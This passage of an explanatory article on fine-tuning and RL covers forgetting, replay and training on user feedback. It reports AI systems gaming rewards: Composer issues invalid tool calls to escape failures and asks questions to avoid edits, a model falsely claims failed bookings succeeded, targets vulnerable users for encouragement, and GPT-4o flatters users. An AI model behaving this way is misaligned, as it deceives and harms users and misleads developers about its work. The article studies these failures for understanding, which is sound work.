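| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

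SFT on Countdown also made Llama 8B worse at ordinary conversation. On a standard set of chat requests, the original model beat GPT-4 41.6% of the time. It never won after SFT, but won 42.0% of the time after RL on the same puzzles.

RL differed from SFT in three ways: it used a KL penalty, compared answers within a group, and trained on the model's own outputs (on-policy data). The researchers tested each. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, doesn't compare answers within a group as GRPO does. It usually taught the models less than GRPO did, but still caused little forgetting. That left on-policy data as the main explanation.

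The data also had to be fairly recent. Models still forgot a lot when they trained on correct answers they had generated before training began. After training on MMLU this way, the smallest Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 0.5 after RL. But when models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they learned as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. This takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step.

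### Why RL stays close to the original model

Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "The answer is 4" 45% of the time, "4" 15% of the time and something wrong 40% of the time. RL rewards both correct answers equally. The smallest change that removes the errors is to scale up both correct answers proportionally, to 75% for "The answer is 4" and 25% for "4". If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher who always writes "4", it loses the other correct answer.

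KL divergence measures the difference. Let p be the original model, c the probability that it answers correctly, and p_c the rescaled version. For any model q that always answers correctly,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_c) + log(1/c)

because p_c(y) = p(y)/c for every correct answer y. The second term is the unavoidable cost of never being wrong, here log(1/0.6), or 0.51. The first term is zero only if q is the rescaled model. For the model that always writes "4", the total is log(1/0.15), or 1.90. If the teacher always wrote an answer that the original model gave 0.1% of the time, it would be 6.9.

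Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that, under idealised conditions, a common family of RL algorithms converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. This happens because RL can only reweight answers that the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards whatever the examples contain, however unlikely the model was to write it.

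Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, showed how learning a new teacher's wording can cause errors on earlier tasks. In their simple model, an answer's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its wording, and the AI gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose "yes" is correct for some old prompt and scores 2, while "no" scores 1.5. If training adds 1 point to the new teacher's usual wording of "no", and this carries over to the old prompt, "no" scores 2.5 and the AI gets the old question wrong, even though every example from the teacher was correct. RL avoids this in their model because it rewards all correct wordings equally, although they assume a perfect reward and an AI that starts with no preference between wordings.

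### Two directions of KL divergence

SFT and RL also differ in which direction of KL divergence they reduce. Let π be the model being trained and π* the ideal model. SFT on examples from π* minimises KL(π*‖π), known as forward KL. For RL with a KL penalty, π* is the best policy from the formula given earlier, which multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward and substituting it into the RL objective gives

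average reward − β KL(π‖π₀) = constant − β KL(π‖π*)

where π₀ is the starting model. RL therefore minimises KL(π‖π*), or reverse KL.

Forward KL averages over the ideal model's replies, so it heavily penalises a model that leaves some of them out. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's replies and penalises those that the ideal model would rarely give. Suppose the ideal model writes short replies 49.5% of the time, long ones 49.5% and medium ones 1%. This distribution has two peaks, and the two measures disagree about which of these models is closer to it:

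| Model | Short / medium / long | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One peak | 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours a model that covers both peaks, and reverse KL favours one that picks a single peak. This suggests that RL should forget more, because it could abandon an old peak for a new one. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why it usually doesn't. The target had a large peak for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Its overlap with the old peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell slightly more with reverse KL (by 0.70) than with forward KL (by 0.64).

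The result reversed when the model had two peaks of its own, one already near the old knowledge. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the other largely intact. Forward KL took probability away from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. A language model can already respond in many ways, so the two-peak case is closer to practice. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new peak was further away, so RL probably offers less protection for a very unfamiliar task. The simulation gives an intuition rather than a proof. The formula above also relies on a KL penalty, although RL mostly preserved old abilities without one.

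### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

If RL causes less forgetting because it keeps the model closer to the original, then distance from the original should predict forgetting under any training method. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and counted any even digit as a correct label for a 4, which made many different sets of labels equally good.

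The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion weights that learned mathematics, chemistry or tool use, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Developers can calculate KL divergence without any of the old data, so it is a convenient warning sign.

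The researchers then worked out which correct labels would change the network's predictions least. After SFT on those labels, the network forgot even less than with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it led the network towards, which SFT can also teach.

The relationship was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. When their smallest Llama model learned MMLU from another model's answers, it moved further than when it learned from its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but lost less on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models that had drifted by almost the same amount on another measure, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The distance a model moves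 is therefore a useful guide to the risk of forgetting, but it doesn't determine how much the model will forget.

### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the earlier comparisons made SFT look worse than it needs to be. They reran the case in which Llama 8B learned MMLU and lost 38.5 points elsewhere, using a lower learning rate (which scales each update to the weights) and a smaller batch size (the number of examples behind each update). With these settings, SFT matched RL's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere.

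Smaller batches allow more updates per pass through the data. With 12,000 examples, two passes give about 190 updates in batches of 128, but 1,500 in batches of 16. The earlier researchers had also tried a lower learning rate, in a test on the models' own answers, but the models learned too little, even with ten passes.

On-policy training still had an advantage. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which a model writes an answer and then adjusts its token probabilities towards those of a second copy that has seen the example answer. The two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On US bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT 7.3 when the researchers allowed an average loss of at most 3 points elsewhere. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, but it too caused severe forgetting when the rate was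 too high.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that the learning rate also mattered more than the source of the responses when a model learned from a teacher's token probabilities. So developers can prevent forgetting without on-policy data, but using it gives them more room for error. They still have to test old abilities while choosing their settings, because Joshi and colleagues found that neither the new task's training loss nor the size of the weight changes revealed which runs were causing severe forgetting.

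Most of the losses were on tests that require a written response, such as code, mathematics and safety prompts. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. As in several earlier experiments, much of the forgetting may therefore have been a change in how the models responded rather than a loss of knowledge.

### Replaying the model's own answers

Replay, which dates to the addition networks of 1989, normally reuses the original answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the old prompts but replaced the old answers with the model's own. The researchers trained models on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. After each task, the current model answered prompts from all the earlier tasks. They scored these answers with each task's usual measure, kept the best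 and mixed them into the training data for the next task. With 5,000 new examples per task, a 1% replay budget meant 50 old prompts with new answers.

Their measure of forgetting, backward transfer, is the average change in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

| Training | Backward transfer | Final average score |
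|---|---|---|
| No replay | −13.93 | 55.0 |
| Original answers, 1% | −4.27 | 62.6 |
| Model's own best answers, 1% | −2.29 | 65.5 |
| Original answers, 10% | −1.37 | 66.1 |
| Model's own best answers, 10% | −0.65 | 65.9 |
| Model's own worst answers, 10% | −3.47 | 65.0 |

Using the model's own answers roughly halved the forgetting at both budgets, but clearly improved the final score only at the 1% budget. A developer who can replay plenty of original data therefore has less to gain.

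The earlier example of formal and casual replies shows why replaying a model's own answers can preserve its behaviour better than replaying the original data. If a share f of the replayed replies is formal and the model writes formal replies with probability q, training pushes the model's log-odds of a formal reply with strength f − q. Suppose the original data was 90% formal but the model learned to be formal only 78% of the time. Replaying the original data pushes the log-odds up with strength 0.12, even before new training has changed the model. Replaying a representative sample of the model's own replies has no effect on the log-odds at first, because f and q are both 0.78. If new training lowers q to 0.60, the same sample pushes the log-odds back up with strength 0.18.

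Being on-policy is not enough, because the model's worst answers were also its own. Many of those answers were presumably wrong, and training on them teaches the model to repeat its errors, whereas the original answers were correct. The researchers add that low-scoring answers tend to be ones the model was unlikely to produce, so imitating them requires larger changes to the weights. The experiment doesn't show which explanation matters more.

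### Replay without the old data

On-policy replay still needs prompts from earlier tasks, which companies that fine-tune someone else's model often don't have. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used public web text in place of these prompts and added a KL penalty on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen models with LoRA on only 1,000 examples of tasks such as writing headlines.

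Without protection against forgetting, the models lost an average of 15.4 points on six general tests. The 14-billion-weight model ended up slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-weight model had been before training. Mixing in one web passage per new example cut the average loss to 5.4 points, and adding a light KL penalty cut it to 2.8, without reducing what the models learned. A penalty ten times stronger eliminated the forgetting but also removed about 40% of the improvement on the new task.

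In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama chat model write its own replay text, much like the pseudopatterns of 1995. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as a research abstract or the start of a Python program. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes in its predictions on that text, and it forgot almost nothing.

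Results with these methods vary. Riemer and colleagues also tried text written by the model, but couldn't make it varied enough to help much. Marek and colleagues found that ordinary training on substitute web text made forgetting worse, while a KL penalty on the same text worked well. Their explanation is that ordinary training makes the model learn the substitute text, whereas the penalty only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

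### When on-policy data is not enough

In *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, on-policy RL prevented forgetting only in combination with two other things. The researchers trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It had 7 billion weights, and they used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ in place and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, W = W₀ + BA. The model learned a series of simulated tasks one after another, with no replay. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

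| Training | Average forgetting (points) | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RL, large pretrained model, LoRA | 0.3 | 81.2% |
| SFT instead of RL | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| A model with 12 million weights | 11.4 | 13.1% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% |

The forgetting score understates how badly the small model did, because it counts only losses after a task has been learned. The small model's success rate fell from about 67% before training to 13%, so it learned little that it could later forget. In the large model, updates for new tasks also had much less effect on the weights that mattered for earlier abilities.

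LoRA's benefit may have little to do with how thin its matrices are. A version with much wider matrices still lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. Training all the weights produced changes that were about ten times larger and much less even across layers, which probably caused the forgetting. LoRA also doesn't prevent forgetting on its own, since Riemer and colleagues used it in all their experiments and still saw forgetting.

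A model also needs spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on mixed English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had almost no spare capacity, so any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Developers often train small models on far more text than efficient training requires, because small models are cheaper to run. The extra training may make these models harder to update.

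Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite, with relative losses rising from 19% in their smallest model to 31% in their largest. They used the same learning rate for every size, chosen from early tests on a 3-billion-weight model. That rate may have been too high for the largest models, which would fit the results of Joshi and colleagues.

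### Repeated training on the same kinds of task

A developer that trains on live requests, as Cursor does, will see the same types of task repeatedly. The formula for the distance to the closest correct model suggests why this needn't disturb much else. That distance is log(1/c), where c is the share of answers that are already correct. It is 0.51 when c is 60%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. As the model improves at a task, further training on it therefore requires less change, provided that the reward depends only on correctness. If the reward also slightly favours one style of correct answer, the model can keep moving towards that style long after the errors have gone.

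RL is less useful for tasks that the model almost never gets right. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, a group of five contains a correct answer only about 0.5% of the time, so the model rarely has anything to learn from. The developer then needs examples from elsewhere and has to accept a larger change in the model.

The same closeness also preserves faults. If 30% of a model's correct answers include an invented reference, and the reward checks only the final result, the rescaled model still invents references in 30% of its correct answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they chose answers for replay by the model's confidence instead of by correctness. This worked nearly as well on average, but on one set of arithmetic problems the final score was 59.6, against 65.0 with the original answers, because the model was confident in some of its wrong answers and kept learning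 from them. Self-distillation did worse still on meeting summaries, scoring 27.8 against 59.7 for ordinary replay. The researchers think the teacher copy made things up and the student learned to do the same.

Most of these experiments measured abilities and refusals, and the rewards were for correct answers or completed tasks. Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also trained on its own responses, yet its misconduct spread well beyond code. On-policy data can limit accidental changes to a model's behaviour, but it doesn't correct a reward for the wrong behaviour.

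## 2025 and 2026: users' reactions as a training signal

A released product gives its developer a steady supply of on-policy data, because every reply comes from the current model. Users' reactions can serve as the reward, such as when they press a thumbs-up button, accept a suggested line of code, or complain in their next message. Collecting these reactions costs far less than paying people to rate answers, but the model learns to do whatever makes users react well, which isn't always what helps them.

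### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o into one update for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The changes involved fresher data, the memory feature and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The reward seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

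The combined model did well on most offline evaluations, which are fixed tests without live users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

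The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI can document the dates, the new reward, the test results and the missing sycophancy test, but it is less sure of the cause. In an early assessment, it said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger. It reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

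The explanation could be right even though each change passed its own test. Suppose the total reward for an honest reply is 0.2 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.12, so RL still favours honesty. All three together cut it by 0.24, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

Removing the thumbs reward wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in pretrained models, although another researcher couldn't reproduce that finding in OpenAI's. It also describes the ELEPHANT benchmark, on which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user whichever side the user took. The human preference datasets that developers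 train on also reward such answers.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to count long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

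### Rewarding heart reactions

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the Meta AI chatbot. All three were trained with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with different weights on heart reactions.

Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict the chance that a message would get a heart, and used its predictions as the reward. They then tested each of the three versions on at least a million prompts from live users.

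| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, hearts rose from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. The 9.7% figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. RL made goodbyes more common even though they didn't necessarily cause the hearts. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts rose most in role-play,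 relationship support and casual companionship.

Before anyone used the prediction model as a reward, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier chat models, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, which shows that a measure can predict users' reactions well and still be a bad target for training.

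A second Meta team reached a similar conclusion about thumbs-up reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The team judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for RL. It used them only to help select example responses for SFT, and based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences.

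Correcting the reward doesn't always stop a habit from growing. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. The prompts contained earlier turns of real conversations, and the model copied and exaggerated their style. The team now cleans up the prompts as well as the reward.

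### Code completion and the value of silence

Programmers react to code suggestions far more often than chat users leave hearts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions interrupt the programmer's work, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

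GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, handled this in 2022 with a separate small model. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%, probably an estimate of the chance that the user would accept it. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with RL. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

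0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion has a higher expected reward than making none exactly when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%. In general, a reward of a for acceptance and −b for rejection puts the threshold at b/(a + b), so rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

To raise the average reward, the developer needs to know how each weight affects it, but there is no formula for a programmer's reaction. The policy gradient theorem solves this problem. Let π(a | s; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a, such as showing a certain suggestion, when the code is in state s. If J is the average reward and R(s, a) the reward for one action, then

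∇J(θ) = average of R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to every weight, and the average is over actions the current model takes in real use. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, in proportion to their rewards.

The proof starts from the average reward in any state, which is the sum of π(a | s) R(s, a) over all possible actions. Only π depends on the weights, and the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, so the slope of the sum is also an average over the model's own actions. The developer can estimate that average from a sample of suggestions and reactions.

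Suppose Tab shows a certain suggestion with probability q. The slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of showing it is

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

With q = 0.5, the slope is 0.0375 when the chance of acceptance is 40%, and −0.0375 when it is 10%. As q approaches zero, the slope does too, whatever the value of p. So if Tab has almost stopped showing some kind of suggestion, it gets almost no evidence that programmers would now accept that kind. Lenders have the same problem when they see repayments only from the applicants they accept.

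The formula also requires reactions to the current model's suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions again. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For example, if programmers accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. This is an improvement for a feature that interrupts people. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code was any better, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and find a bug in it later.

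### Two ways around the reward

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete longer tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers can simulate a computer accurately but struggle to simulate the person giving instructions, so Cursor trains Composer on its interactions with real users. Each training cycle takes five hours, which keeps the data almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version of the model being trained.

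In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. But how often edits stay in the code is a better measure than how often programmers first accept them, because programmers have time to find faults after accepting an edit.

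Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A discarded example contributes nothing to the policy gradient, just like one with a reward of 0. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.4, so an invalid call would be the better choice. A reward of 0 makes sense for Tab's silence, which is sometimes the right response, but an invalid call is never right. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

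The second problem was harder to spot, because a good agent should ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. At Meta, rewards based on users' reactions had made questions rarer. In both cases, training changed how often the model asked questions without regard to whether the user needed them.

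### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users, who want their work done, are less forgiving. If the reward captures what they want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack works like a bug report.

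The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters. The thumbs reward measured users' approval, and users in the A/B test approved of the new version. More approval couldn't have revealed the fault, because the model earned it partly through flattery. Users' feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days, but its staff had to interpret that feedback and overrule the earlier results. If Hardt's stable signal includes flattery, a faster training cycle only makes the model learn to flatter sooner.

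Cursor's own examples also don't fully fit the argument. The reward didn't cover broken tool calls at all, and Cursor found the decline in edits through separate monitoring. A successful hack keeps the score high, so developers can find it only by checking something else.

Meta's twelfth character model is a better example of live users exposing a fault. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful updates. But a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed. The test caught the fault because it measured actual engagement, while the reward models only predicted which replies people would find engaging. Nie and colleagues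 now try to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. However, a character that kept lonely people talking for longer than was good for them would count as a success in the same A/B test.

Users also can't give a bad rating for a failure they don't see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Unlike a programmer, who may discover broken code by running it, these users gave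 their ratings before they could check whether the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Even such a small group can affect what the model learns if the model can tell who belongs to it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement gets a reward of +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the average reward for encouragement is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and it learns not to encourage anyone. If the conversation reveals who is vulnerable, the reward in those conversations is +1, however rare they are, so the model learns to encourage those users. An ideal learner can treat legal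 letters and text messages differently for the same reason, whatever their shares of the data. A developer who looked only at the average rating would see it rise.

The simulation made targeting easier than it might be in practice. The vulnerable users' background details implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The researchers also acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products.

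The remedies were only partly successful. Mixing safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added in 2025 might therefore catch a model that flatters everyone but miss one that manipulates only a few people.

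Cursor's argument is strongest when users can check the result and the model is rewarded only after they have done so. Code that stays in a project for weeks comes closer to meeting these conditions than a thumbs-up given seconds after a reply.

### Whose conversations providers may use

Most large providers may train on conversations from personal accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says this applies to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless the user opts out. Anthropic began asking users for permission in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agree.

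GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) made training on interaction data the default for Copilot's individual plans from April 24, 2026. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and seen higher acceptance rates.

The table also includes the terms from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026), Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a September 2026 copy of Cursor's terms on the website ConductAtlas, and Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026).

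| Service | Training on personal accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default, with an opt-out | OpenAI, Engadget |
| Claude | Only if the user allows it, apart from chats flagged for safety review | Anthropic |
| Gemini | On by default, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Google, Engadget |
| Microsoft Copilot | On by default for conversation activity, off for voice | Engadget |
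| Grok | On by default, including public posts on X | Engadget |
| Meta AI | No opt-out in the US; people in the UK and EU can object | Engadget |
| GitHub Copilot | On by default, with an opt-out | GitHub |
| Cursor | Allowed unless "Privacy Mode" is on | Cursor, ConductAtlas |

Engadget lists Claude among the services that train by default, but Anthropic says every user must choose the setting. In November 2026, Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?* found the controls for ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude still in place.

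Rating a reply can override these settings. If someone who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. If a Gemini user who has turned off "Keep activity" submits feedback, Google may use that feedback and the last 24 hours of chats to improve its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them.

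Business customers have more protection. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their data by default, and GitHub's new policy excludes its Business and Enterprise plans. But Anthropic's terms for commercial products also make an exception for conversations that a user rates.

These terms set out what the companies may do with the data, but not how much of it they use or whether it serves as examples, rewards or tests. Under these terms, the feedback probably differs from the deployment distribution, because it comes mostly from personal accounts and disproportionately from people who press the feedback buttons. If a company uses the same model for its business customers, the answers those customers get will also reflect what the people who gave feedback liked.

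## 2025 and 2026: how rewarded habits spread to other tasks

A reward can favour a habit by accident, as Meta's reward for heart reactions did when it taught a chatbot to say goodbye. Even if a developer applies such a reward to only some kinds of prompt, the habit can spread to others, as a habit of mentioning goblins did in ChatGPT.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for overused phrases, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. The model mostly used them in metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

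GPT-5.4 used such words even more, so OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in them as in the rest.

The prompt's playful tone explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared responses from RL that contained creature words with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the responses with creature words. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

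OpenAI had applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality. But it found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The habit could still be much rarer without the prompt. For example, if both rates tripled, they might go from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

In the released product, the growth was much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. The two releases probably differed in other ways too, so these figures don't contradict the training data, but they suggest that the habit spread most to personalities that resembled Nerdy.

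### Why the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. Some of those responses become examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The fourth step can separate a habit from its original prompt. Suppose a model uses creature words in 36% of its Nerdy responses and 1% of the others. If 2.5% of SFT examples are Nerdy responses, 1.9% of all examples contain a creature word. If the developer selects examples by score and Nerdy responses make up 20% of them, the figure rises to 8%. An ideal learner would learn the two rates separately if the Nerdy prompt stayed attached to its responses. If the developer removed the prompt, the model would learn the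 average rate and use it for every prompt. Copying therefore spreads the habit to other prompts, but the reward or the selection of examples causes its overall growth.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses were excluded. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the model's context not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant, but the habit remained in the model's weights.

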